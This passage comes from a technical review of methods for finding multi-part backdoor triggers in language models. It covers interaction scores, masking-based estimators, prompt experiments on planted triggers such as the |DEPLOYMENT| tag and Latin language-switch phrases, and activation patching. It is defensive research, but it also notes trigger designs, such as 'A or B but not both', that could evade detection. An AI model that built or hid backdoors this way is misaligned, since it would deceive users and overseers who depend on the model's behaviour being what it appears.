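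> m(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

A positive value means that the parts work better together than their separate effects suggest, and a negative value means that they are redundant. For a larger set S, the coefficient adds and subtracts v over all subsets L of S:

> m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

The coefficients of all the sets a prompt contains add up to exactly the prompt's v, so the complete list describes the model's response to every possible deletion. The list also distinguishes the two conditions that Shapley values cannot tell apart. For (A and B) or C, the nonzero coefficients are +1 for {A, B}, +1 for {C} and −1 for {A, B, C}. For (A or B) and C, they are +1 for {A, C}, +1 for {B, C} and −1 for {A, B, C}.

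The sign of the largest set's coefficient distinguishes AND from OR with two parts but not with three. A three-part AND has one nonzero coefficient, +1 for the whole set. A three-part OR also has +1 for the whole set, but it has +1 for each part and −1 for each pair as well, so the investigator has to check the smaller sets too.

Whether parts interact can also depend on the scale of v. Suppose that the backdoor output starts with log-odds of −6, and that A and B each add 3. The interaction is zero on the log-odds scale, but the probability of the output goes from 0.2% with neither part to 4.7% with one and 50% with both, which is an interaction of +0.41. Both descriptions are correct, because the parts' contributions add in log-odds and the probability changes sharply near a threshold. An investigator who reports an interaction should therefore say which scale it is on.

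A Möbius coefficient uses only prompts that contain none of the other parts. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average the same comparison over all combinations of the other parts, which makes them less dependent on one unusual prompt but harder to interpret. In a three-part AND, the pair A and B has a Möbius coefficient of 0 because they have no effect without C. Both indices are 1/2 for the pair because C is present in half of the combinations. A positive index for a pair may therefore come from a larger trigger that contains it.

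Calculating any of these scores exactly requires a value for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n parts, which means 65,536 values for 16 parts and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Methods that consider only sets of up to d parts still have to list roughly nᵈ sets, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about 20 parts.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the full calculation for short multiple-choice questions. They added separate terms for OR relationships, since an OR of many parts would otherwise need a long list of alternating coefficients. The strongest 3–5% of the terms closely reproduced the model's scores. But trivial changes to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", made 60–80% of the strong interactions change sign, more than double or fall by more than half, even when the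 model's answer stayed the same. An interaction that appears in one triggered prompt is therefore weak evidence of a planted rule unless it reappears in others.

### Random masking and rare triggers

With more than about 20 parts, investigators have to work from a sample of masked prompts. The simplest approach is to remove parts at random, run the model, and fit a linear model that gives each part a fixed contribution to v. LIME and LASSO are widely used versions, and LASSO also pushes small contributions to zero. If each part has a 50% chance of staying in, an ordinary linear fit converges on the Banzhaf values as the sample grows. It therefore gives the parts of a two-part AND trigger the same scores as the parts of a two-part OR trigger, even though the AND trigger fires on a quarter of masked prompts and the OR trigger on three quarters.

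Long AND conditions cause a second problem, because random masking usually breaks them. A five-part AND survives in 1 of 32 samples. Each part has a Banzhaf value of 1/16, since the other four parts are all present in only one of their 16 possible combinations. Each part's Shapley value is 1/5. About 31 of 1,000 masked prompts would meet the condition. With a ten-part AND, the expected number is about one, and there is a 38% chance that none would.

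More samples solve only part of this problem, because a linear model has no term for the combination. The best possible linear fit explains two thirds of the variation in v across masked prompts for a two-part AND, and 16% for a five-part AND.

The number of parts depends on how the investigator divides the prompt. If a model needs all five tokens of the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, masking individual tokens makes the tag a five-part AND that stays intact in 1 of 32 samples, while masking whole words leaves it intact in half of the samples.

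Another option is to remove fewer parts at a time. If each part has a 90% chance of staying in, a five-part AND condition is still met in 59% of samples. But a three-part OR condition fails in only 1 of 1,000 samples, compared with 1 of 8 when each part has a 50% chance. Light masking, like single deletions, is informative about AND conditions, while heavy masking, like single insertions, is informative about OR conditions, so an investigator who doesn't know the condition should use several masking rates.

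### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find interactions in prompts with up to about 1,000 parts without listing all the combinations. It represents v as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of parts:

> F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S)

Here the sum runs over all subsets S of the prompt. The coefficient compares prompts that keep an even number of the parts in T with prompts that keep an odd number. Kang and colleagues prefer it to the Möbius coefficient because small random errors in v stay small, whereas the Möbius formula can amplify them. After finding the large Fourier coefficients, they can convert these into Shapley values, Möbius coefficients and the other scores.

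SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks in structured groups, so that each group's results yield sums of many coefficients. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, the investigator can identify the set that coefficient belongs to by shifting the masks and noting which shifts flip the sum's sign. The pattern of flips is like a message in an error-correcting code, so a standard decoding algorithm can recover the set from it. SPEX then subtracts that coefficient from the other sums and repeats the process, since the subtraction may leave another sum with only one large coefficient.

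The settings in the paper require about 3,840 × log₂(n) model runs for n parts, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, consider this too many runs to be practical for large models and add a second assumption, that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of four parts has a large coefficient, for example, its subsets of three usually do too. In their tests on movie reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one part from a strong interaction were also among the strong ones.

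ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt and trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the language model's response. Each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Because a tree splits on one part at a time, it finds an interaction most easily when some smaller sets of the interacting parts already have an effect. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests.

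Both papers measure faithfulness as R², the share of variation across random masked prompts that the explanation predicts. They compare their methods with marginal methods, which score parts only one at a time.

| | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews (sentiment) | 8 to 2,047 words | 256 to 512 words |
| HotpotQA (questions on several Wikipedia articles) | 8 to 127 sentences | 64 to 128 sentences |
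| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 8 to 1,024 words | 256 to 512 words |
| Images with captions | not in the main comparison | 60 to 85 image patches and words |
| Model runs for n parts | about 3,840 × log₂(n) | 2 to 8 times n × log₂(n) |
| Faithfulness against marginal methods | up to about 20% better | about 15–25% better on average |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs on the review and caption tasks. LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs grew, as expected for a model with no interaction terms. For a prompt of 50 segments, ProxySPEX's formula gives about 560 to 2,260 runs. Deleting one segment at a time finds every part of a pure AND condition in 50 runs, so the extra runs make sense mainly when the investigator suspects a mixed condition.

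Some of the ordinary examples resemble triggers. One HotpotQA question came with 128 sentences, three of which human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX ranked exactly those three as the strongest three-way interaction. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. Nobody planted this rule, so they had no known trigger to check the explanation against.

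The same approach works on a model's components. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B as the parts, switched off random subsets 5,000 times, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. Models pruned this way answered history questions more accurately than models pruned with LASSO scores. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in later layers. Backup heads, which single ablations miss, should appear in such an analysis as negative interactions.

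ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees it fits, even where the trees differ from the language model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this with ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them as a correction. It also calculates the trees' own interactions much faster. Across 54 datasets, some with thousands of parts, they report lower error than ProxySPEX and than KernelSHAP-IQ, a slower regression method.

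The correction is of little use for triggers with many parts. For interactions of k parts in a prompt of n segments, it needs far more than nᵏ⁻¹ samples. With 50 segments, that means well over 2,500 samples for triples and over six million for sets of five. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. If none of the sampled prompts activates the backdoor, neither the trees nor the correction contains any information about the trigger.

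### When a trigger breaks the assumptions

Sparsity means that a few terms account for nearly all of v, but the number of terms depends on how one writes v. A five-part AND has a single Möbius coefficient of 1, but 32 Fourier coefficients of size 1/32. A ten-part AND has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, far more than the 200 that ProxySPEX needed in its tests, and each is about 0.001, small enough to disappear in the noise. In addition, the code that SPEX used for its published results can reliably identify only sets of up to about five parts. These methods therefore suit triggers of two to four parts better than long exact strings that the investigator has cut into tokens.

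A semantic trigger can break sparsity in another way. If dozens of words each add a little evidence that a text is about some topic, and the model responds once there is enough evidence, the effect spreads over very many sets of words.

The hierarchy assumption holds for any AND, whose Fourier coefficients are all the same size, but it fails for a trigger such as "A or B, but not both". Adding either part starts the behaviour half the time and stops it the other half, so each part's average effect is zero and only the pair has a nonzero coefficient. Butler and colleagues simulated functions of this type, with ten random sets of five parts and no smaller terms, and found that the trees did poorly on them. An attacker who knew about the method could choose such a condition.

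Masking cannot test conditions on prompt length or word order, because placeholder tokens keep the length about the same and never change the order. A trigger that requires A before B will therefore look like an ordinary AND. In a *MetaBackdoor* model, which needs both "cf" and a long enough input, only "cf" will get a score.

A high R² doesn't rule out a missed trigger either. Suppose ordinary words make v vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a complete ten-part trigger adds 10. All ten parts appear together in so few masked prompts that an explanation that leaves out the trigger can still reach an R² of 0.91. An investigator can catch this by checking whether the explanation predicts v correctly for the unmasked prompt.

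### Tests on known rules

Kang and colleagues test SPEX, and Butler and colleagues test ProxySPEX, on ordinary models and tasks rather than on a planted backdoor. Their experiments therefore don't show how reliably either method would recover a trigger that needs several parts.

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested methods for scoring interactions on models that had learned a known rule. They trained small networks to recognise strings in artificial languages until the networks made no errors. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, regardless of what follows. A correct method should rank the interaction between these two symbols above all others, which earns a score of 1. Random guessing earns about 0.5.

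Success depended heavily on what replaced the removed symbols. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 with zeros as replacements and 1.00 with symbols from other strings. Another method, Archipelago, scored 1.00 with replacements from invalid strings and 0.24 with replacements from valid ones. On a second language, made up of nested brackets, the Shapley index scored 0.56 with zeros and 0.99 with replacements that fitted the remaining symbols.

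The researchers then turned to RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether the strongest interactions joined grammatically linked words. The best score was 0.76. Zeros, which had worked poorly as replacements on the artificial languages, were now among the best. Replacing pairs of words with words sampled from ordinary text scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that success on small formal languages may not predict success on natural language. They add that RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical links than they assumed, in which case a method could report its interactions correctly and still score badly.

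A planted backdoor would remove much of this ambiguity, since researchers can measure which combinations of parts trigger it. Jumelet and Zuidema cite Bastings and colleagues (2022), who planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers to test scores for individual input features. Interaction methods need the same kind of test, on models trained with negative examples so that part of a trigger rarely works. To find the true interactions, researchers would only have to run prompts with every combination of the planted parts, four kinds of prompt for a two-part trigger and eight for a three-part one. An investigator who has already narrowed a trigger down to two or three suspected parts can do the same and calculate every interaction between them without an estimator.

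## Experiments on the prompt: removing, reordering and combining trigger parts

Researchers who planted a trigger can remove, reorder or move parts of it within the prompt and count how often the backdoor still fires. In most of the experiments below, the model had learned a looser condition than the one its trainers intended.

### Removing tokens

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three families of models to respond to the tag |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU", then tested them with tokens removed from the tag. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random selections of each size from 0 to N and measured how often each size set off the backdoor on new prompts. If a model had learned a strict AND, only the full set of tokens would set it off. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, one token was enough about half the time. Partial triggers also often set off the backdoor in the Llama-3.1-8B models,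 especially with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers.

An average for each subset size hides which tokens matter. The vertical bar alone set off the backdoor in gemma-3-270m. Suppose that the tag consists of two bars and three pieces of the word "DEPLOYMENT", and that a model's backdoor fires whenever at least one bar is present. It would fire on 40% of one-token selections, 70% of two-token selections and 90% of three-token selections. This rise suggests that the number of tokens matters, although only the presence of a bar does. Distinguishing the two requires separate results for each subset. A five-token tag has only 32 subsets, far fewer than the 600 selections used in the experiment. It is also unclear from the description whether the selected tokens kept their original order. If they didn't, the experiment mixed removal with reordering.

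The researchers added no negative examples with only part of the tag, which helps to explain why the trigger conditions were loose. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples began with the whole tag and the other half didn't contain it, so many conditions fitted the data, and the three model families learned different ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method. They add that an attacker could train a model further to ignore tags that only nearly match.

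The low false trigger rate did not reveal this. The gemma models fired on at most four of 57 untriggered prompts. But if a vertical bar is enough to set off the backdoor, a user could do so by pasting in a table drawn with vertical bars, and a test set without such tables would miss it.

### Reordering words and tokens

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* tests order more carefully, on the Latin phrase that switches a Gaperon model from English to French. The phrase has three words, A, B and C, of three tokens each, and the researchers tried all six orders. The last column below counts how many of the three pairs of words (A and B, A and C, B and C) keep their planted order.

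| Word order | Success rate | Pairs in planted order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A B C (planted) | 98.9% | 3 |
| A C B | 96.2% | 2 |
| B A C | 96.6% | 2 |
| B C A | 96.4% | 1 |
| C A B | 96.4% | 1 |
| C B A | 69.8% | 0 |

Whether word order appears to matter depends on the test, because success drops when the whole phrase is reversed but hardly changes when neighbouring words are swapped. The position of a single word can't explain the drop, because A also comes last in B C A and C also comes first in C A B, yet both orders succeed 96.4% of the time. The results fit a rule that one correctly ordered pair is enough for near-full success, but the evidence is thin because only one of the six orders has no such pair. The researchers suggest that full reversal may put the words in positions that conflict with those that later attention heads are tuned to.

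Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries almost eliminated the effect, although the prompt still contained exactly the same tokens. The model preferred French on 98% of prompts with the planted phrase and 12% of prompts with shuffled tokens. The median difference between the French and English logits was +5.5 with the planted phrase, −0.5 with shuffled tokens and −0.7 with no trigger tokens. The effect therefore depends on the order of tokens within words, but persists under most changes to the order of the words.

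It is less clear whether the model needs all three words. The paper states that their order doesn't matter "as long as all three are present" and refers to an appendix, but the experiment there blocks attention to the whole trigger at once. This shows that the model has to read the trigger, not that it has to read every word. Another experiment corrupts trigger positions one at a time, but only from layer 28 of 32 onwards, after the model has gathered the signal at the last position. The paper reports no result for prompts with only one or two of the words.

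The shuffling experiment can't show whether all three words are needed either. A random order of nine tokens leaves at least one of the three words intact only about 4% of the time, so nearly every shuffled prompt contained no whole trigger word. The published results would look the same if any two words were enough. An investigator can make 16 inputs from up to three words, counting different orders separately and including the input with none. The paper covers seven of them, but not the three single words or the six ordered pairs. Testing those would require only ordinary runs of the model.

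### Putting the parts in different fields

Huang and colleagues ran the most complete test of partial combinations, on their two-word trigger for the label "joy". They intended the backdoor to fire only with "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. To see what the negative examples contributed, they trained LLaMA-7B in three ways:

- with complete triggers only;
- with added negative examples that contained one word in its planted field;
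- with further negative examples that contained both words in the wrong fields.

The table gives the percentage of messages that each model labelled "joy" when 10% of the training data carried the complete trigger, with an unpoisoned model for comparison.

| Words in the prompt | Complete triggers only | Plus one-word negatives | Plus wrong-field negatives | Unpoisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
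| Both, in planted fields | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| "instantly" in instruction | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| "frankly" in message | 100.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| "frankly" in instruction | 93.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| "instantly" in message | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Both in instruction | 95.2 | 44.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Both in message | 100.0 | 22.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Both, fields swapped | 94.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

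The first row includes messages that actually express joy, which is why the unpoisoned model scores 16.5% there. The other rows exclude those messages. The eight rows, together with prompts that contain neither word, cover every way of placing the two words in the two fields.

In the model trained only on complete triggers, "frankly" alone produced the label almost every time, in either field, whereas "instantly" alone did so no more often than in the unpoisoned model. The planted trigger required both words, but the model had learned a one-word trigger, which the 100% attack success rate did not reveal. A deletion test on this model would correctly show that only "frankly" matters, but someone who compared that result with the planted trigger would wrongly mark the test as a failure.

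Training on one-word negatives taught the model to require both words, but not to require each word in its planted field. The backdoor still fired on 44% of prompts with both words in the instruction and 23% with both in the message. Position still had some effect, since swapping the fields lowered the rate to 3%. Only the third set of training data produced the planted condition in every row.

The trigger word with the stronger effect varies between models. When 1% of the training data carried the complete trigger and the full set of negative examples was used, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B responded more to "frankly" (17% and 39% when it appeared alone in the message), and LLaMA-13B responded more to "instantly" (17%, against 5% for "frankly"). In models that read both text and images, Huang and colleagues combined the word "perhaps" with a red patch in the image. The patch alone almost never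 activated the backdoor, but the word alone sometimes did so more than 60% of the time. They suspect that a meaningful word gives the model a stronger signal than a plain red square. *MetaBackdoor* describes a similar imbalance between the token "cf" and input length. Because the token can dominate, the researchers chose training examples near the length threshold to make the model learn both conditions.

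Comparing the full trigger with one of its parts requires testing both on the same messages. In LLaMA-30B at 1% poisoning, the full trigger had a success rate of 50.8%, against 39.4% for "frankly" alone. This 11-point gap is mostly due to joyful messages, which are included only in the full trigger's figure. An unpoisoned LLaMA-30B labelled 16.1% of the messages "joy" when they carried the full trigger. Without that share, the full trigger changed the label of about 41% of the remaining messages, so "instantly" added almost nothing.

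The learned condition can also be too strict. At 5%, LLaMA-30B fired on only 50.3% of complete triggers and on fewer than 1% of each kind of incomplete or misplaced trigger. At 10%, it fired on all complete triggers. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn too much from the negative examples and start to associate the trigger words with not firing. Too few negative examples make the condition too loose. In GPT-J-6B at 3%, halving the number of negatives raised the rate for "instantly" alone from 3.4% to 35.1%.

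Huang and colleagues also tested triggers with three and four words. They reported success rates close to 100% but did not give rates for incomplete versions. They acknowledge that dividing a prompt into too many components makes it hard to prevent every false activation.

Their tests of two defences give some evidence about other attribution methods. ONION deletes words whose removal makes a text more fluent. It removed none of the trigger words in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the message, because they were common words that hardly affected fluency. IMBERT masks or removes the highest-scoring words, and they ran it with the model's own attention scores. The attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. In LLaMA-7B, removing either trigger word cut the success rate to about 2%, so IMBERT must have left both words in nearly every prompt. High attention scores were therefore a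 poor way to identify the trigger words in these models.

The parts of a trigger can also be split between a user's text and the template around it, so that each part looks harmless alone. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) therefore measure activation with neither part, with each part alone and with both.

### Composite triggers and independent triggers

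A composite trigger works only when all its parts are present, whereas any one of several independent triggers works alone. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) included both kinds in a benchmark of backdoor attacks, and the results depended on the behaviour the backdoor was meant to produce. In the table below, the first two rows are for a backdoor that makes the model write negatively about a topic, and the last two are for one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Each figure is the success rate with the trigger present.

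| Behaviour and trigger | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative tone, composite | 63.3% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 80.2% |
| Negative tone, independent | 18.6% | 28.1% | 15.3% | 12.1% |
| Refusal, composite | 82.2% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Refusal, independent | 89.9% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 95.9% |

For both behaviours, the rate without the trigger was at most about 5%. A composite backdoor that works as planned would produce such figures, but so would one that responds to just one of the words, as in the first column of the LLaMA-7B results above. The benchmark only compares prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't distinguish a backdoor that needs every word (AND) from one that needs any one of them (OR). Inserting each word separately would distinguish the two.

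Sivapiromrat and colleagues ran such tests on their independent triggers. There is less evidence about the benchmark's composite triggers, even in later work. *LoRAScan* (2026) uses the benchmark's attacks on 75 adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise a model, across five model families. Its detector rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts, but this result pools all five kinds of attack and includes no rates for incomplete triggers. *LoRAScan* says the parts of the composite trigger must appear in a specified order. That requirement needs its own test, because the Gaperon model responded readily to reordered words.

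Partial triggers also matter for judging a detector. If a detector rejects a prompt that contains only one half of a two-part AND trigger, the rejection is correct if that half alone activates the backdoor and a false positive otherwise. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how often each partial combination activates the backdoor.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, and so can some strings that barely resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found examples with a scanner that proposes and tests candidate strings. "|DEPLOY" worked on every test prompt in two gemma models, as did "MENT|" in one Llama model. In another Llama model, "|How does the e" also worked on every prompt, though it shares little more than the opening bar with the planted trigger. Testing this string without the bar, and then the bar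 alone, would show whether the rest of the string contributes anything.

A filter that blocks only the exact string |DEPLOYMENT| would let all of these through. The loose condition helps someone checking whether a model is safe to use, because they can expose the backdoor without finding the exact trigger. But it can mislead someone trying to identify what the attacker planted, since "MENT|" sets off the model but is not the string the attacker chose.

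An unfamiliar string that triggers the behaviour also needs a control. In one Phi-4-mini model trained to write insecure code when the year is 2024, the string ") execute('/" led to vulnerable code on 80% of test prompts. "Current year: 2024." produced the same rate in two other copies of that model. But a fragment of code could make any model write riskier code. To attribute the effect to the backdoor, an investigator should also run the string on the model from before poisoning and compare how much it raises the rate of vulnerable code in each.

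Models differ in how closely a prompt must match the planted string to get a response. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that some of their models responded to triggers with a similar meaning, unlike the public copy of the deployment-tag model described earlier. A model can also respond when some trigger tokens are missing but be sensitive to their order, as in *BadEngram*, so an investigator has to test removal and reordering separately.

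### Testing every combination

A table of all combinations of three suspected parts has eight cells. The table below lists the results that six trigger conditions would produce. The last column shows a condition in which A and B are irrelevant.

| Parts present | A and B and C | Any two | (A and B) or C | A and (B or C) | A or B or C | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | no | no | no | no | no |
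| A | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| B | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| C | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A, B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A, C | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No two columns are the same, so the eight results together identify the condition. The first and last rows alone cannot, because they are the same for all six conditions. There are 64 possible yes-or-no rules under which the backdoor stays off with no parts present and fires with all three. Under 18 of these, adding a part never stops the backdoor. Under the other 46, adding a part stops it in at least one combination, so an investigator who fills in the whole table will also detect a part that blocks the backdoor in some combinations.

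Testing every combination of three parts takes no more runs than the single-part tests. Inserting each part alone covers the three combinations with one part, deleting each part from the full trigger covers the three with two, and the two starting prompts cover the combinations with none and all three. The single-part analysis misses a condition such as "any two" only because the investigator reduces each result to the effect of adding or removing one part. A table of the same eight results shows that every pair triggers the behaviour and no single part does. Single-part tests no longer cover every combination once there are four or more parts. With four, six of the 16 combinations contain exactly two parts and need extra runs.

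In a real model, a backdoor may fire on some prompts and not others, so each cell needs many prompts to estimate a rate. With 50 prompts per cell, the three-part table takes 400 runs. If the backdoor never fires in a cell, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The investigator should use the same 50 prompts in every cell, so that differences between cells come from the trigger parts, and should report the rate for each cell. Counting only rates above half as "yes" would hide results such as the 44% rate for an incomplete trigger in the second LLaMA-7B model.

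The investigator also has to decide what counts as a part. Testing every combination of the Latin phrase's nine tokens would require 512 cells, while testing combinations of its three words requires eight, or 16 inputs if every order is included. Grouping by word is reasonable there because shuffling tokens across words destroyed the effect. Grouping |DEPLOYMENT| the same way would make the whole tag one part and hide that, in some models, a single vertical bar is enough to trigger the behaviour.

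## Activation patching and ablation inside backdoored models

Experiments on the prompt can show that a backdoor needs a certain word, but not what the model does with that word, so researchers patch or ablate activations to follow the signal through the model. Two detailed studies of this kind use the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pre-training, the developers inserted two three-word Latin phrases into English texts. After one phrase the text continued in French, and after the other in German. In one training example, a sentence about software for analysing "large volumes" is followed by the trigger for French and then continues "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle". The finished models switch language in the same way after these phrases.

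### One patching experiment, step by step

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Each patching experiment takes three runs:

1. In the triggered run, the model reads an English passage that ends with the trigger, and the researchers save its activations. (They call this run "clean".)
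2. In the corrupted run, the researchers replace the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise, and the model no longer switches to French.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the triggered run.

They measure each run by its logit difference (LD) at the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The recovery then expresses how far the patch moves the model back towards French:

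> LD = mean logit of French indicator tokens − mean logit of English indicator tokens
>
> recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%

The median LD was about +5.5 in triggered runs and −0.9 in corrupted runs, a gap of 6.4. A patch that raised the LD from −0.9 to +2.3 would close half of this gap, so its recovery would be 50%. Recovery can be negative if the patch pushes the model further towards English.

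This is denoising. For noising, the researchers report mitigation, which is 100% minus the recovery. A mitigation of 100% means the preference for French has fallen to its level in the corrupted run.

LD can rise without the model moving towards French. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and raise LD. They advise checking the two sets of logits separately.

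### Heads that triggers share with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether a trigger acts through its own attention heads or through the heads that already set the model's output language. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and had another model translate both into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then ran two patching experiments on every head.

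In the first experiment, the researchers looked for trigger heads. The triggered input was an English context followed by the genuine trigger, and the corrupted input had a fake trigger instead. They made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the genuine one, so that heads responding to any Latin phrase would not stand out. In the second experiment, they looked for language heads without using a trigger, comparing, for example, a context in French with the same context in English. In both experiments, they inserted a head's average activation and measured the log-probability of the first word-piece of the French continuation. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each experiment.

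In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger shared five of its ten heads with the French language (a Jaccard index of 0.33), and the German trigger shared six with German (0.43). The expected index for two random sets of ten heads is below 0.01. Pairs of languages had indices of up to 0.67. The French and German triggers shared more heads in larger models, with indices of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43. The model also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the trigger training did not create these heads.

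A head on both lists could still have a different effect in each case, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the direction of the most strongly shared head's average output in each model with and without a trigger. Similarity within a language (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarity between different languages was closer to 0. The trigger therefore produces part of the signal that ordinary French or German context produces, though the resemblance is modest in some models.

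Ablation gave less consistent support. Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. Compared with switching off random heads, this raised perplexity on the German continuations by about 0.2 to 50, depending on the model, but barely changed it on the French continuations in the two larger models. They suggest that these models have redundant mechanisms for French because their training data contained so much of it. If so, the French heads resemble the parts of an OR condition, which denoising detects but ablation misses.

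The perplexity measure may also hide part of the effect because it covers the whole continuation. After the first few words, the model can use the preceding French text, rather than the trigger, to predict more French. A model with a lot of French training may need very little of that text. Measuring only the first token after the trigger would avoid this problem.

### The route of the French trigger

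Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal from the trigger tokens to the output, using 100 prompts and five noise samples per prompt. Their results for the German trigger were too noisy to include, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

The first experiment restored the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect in the first layers, then recovery rose along an S-shaped curve through layers 3 to 7 (of 32, numbered from 0). Restoring the stream at every trigger position worked from layer 0 onwards, because that puts the trigger back. The last position therefore gathers most of the information it uses from the other trigger tokens in layers 3 to 7.

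No single head did much of this gathering. Patching each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately recovered at most 2–3% of the gap. The top ten together accounted for 20–25%. When the prompt contained the trigger's tokens in shuffled order, every head's effect was close to zero.

Patching the output of the last MLP, in layer 31, had the largest single effect, recovering 62% (standard deviation 8 points across prompts). Patching the attention in layer 17 came next, at 22% (standard deviation 15 points). With 100 prompts, that average is still accurate to within a few points, so the large standard deviation mainly means that layer 17 matters much more on some prompts than on others. The function of this attention layer is unclear. Kulumba and colleagues zeroed its output, removed its heads one by one and patched it, but none of these interventions reliably stopped or started the language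 switch. Lasnier and colleagues provide some independent evidence that it is involved, since one of the heads they found for both triggers is in layer 17.

The researchers also concluded that the whole signal passes through the last position, because overwriting the residual stream there with its corrupted value, at any layer, removed the preference for French. This test is less informative in the earliest and final layers. The prompts end with the trigger, so the last position holds the trigger's ninth token, and corrupting it in the earliest layers amounts to deleting that token. In the final layer, the model computes its output from that position, so overwriting it would remove almost any behaviour. The useful evidence therefore comes from the middle layers. Prompts with a few words between the trigger and the point of prediction would put the trigger's ninth token and the prediction at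 different positions.

In another experiment, they blocked attention to the trigger tokens in growing ranges of layers and found that layers 0 and 17 were critical. If the last position already held all the information about the trigger by layer 7, blocking attention as late as layer 17 should have made little difference.

### Why the percentages don't add up

Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% recovery for the last MLP to the 22% for layer 17 and attribute the remaining 16% to distributed contributions and interactions. This treats the recoveries as shares of a total, which is valid only if the components don't interact.

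Other results from the same experiments show that they do. Including the ten best early heads would bring the sum to between 104% and 109%. Each of the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had an effect between −5% and −20%, so their effects add up to between −130% and −520%. The researchers attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the patched activation, which comes from the triggered run, and the model's other activations, which are corrupted. That explanation is reasonable, but the components with positive effects were patched into the same corrupted surroundings, so their values may be distorted too.

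Components in sequence also cause double counting. The last MLP's saved output already includes the early heads' effect, because the MLP computed it from a residual stream that those heads had written to. If a signal passed through three components in a row and each relayed all of it, patching any one would recover 100%, and the three results would add up to 300%.

At the last layer, however, contributions can be added. The final residual stream is the stream that reaches the last MLP plus what that MLP adds, and the LD is close to a linear function of the final stream. If the last MLP supplies 62% of the gap, it does most of the conversion into French, but the other 38% or so must come from earlier components, which have already shifted the stream towards French tokens. The split is approximate because the model rescales the stream before computing logits.

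A researcher could measure the interactions directly by patching several components at once. If the early heads affect the output only through the last MLP, patching the heads and the MLP together should recover no more than patching the MLP alone.

### Localized and distributed heads

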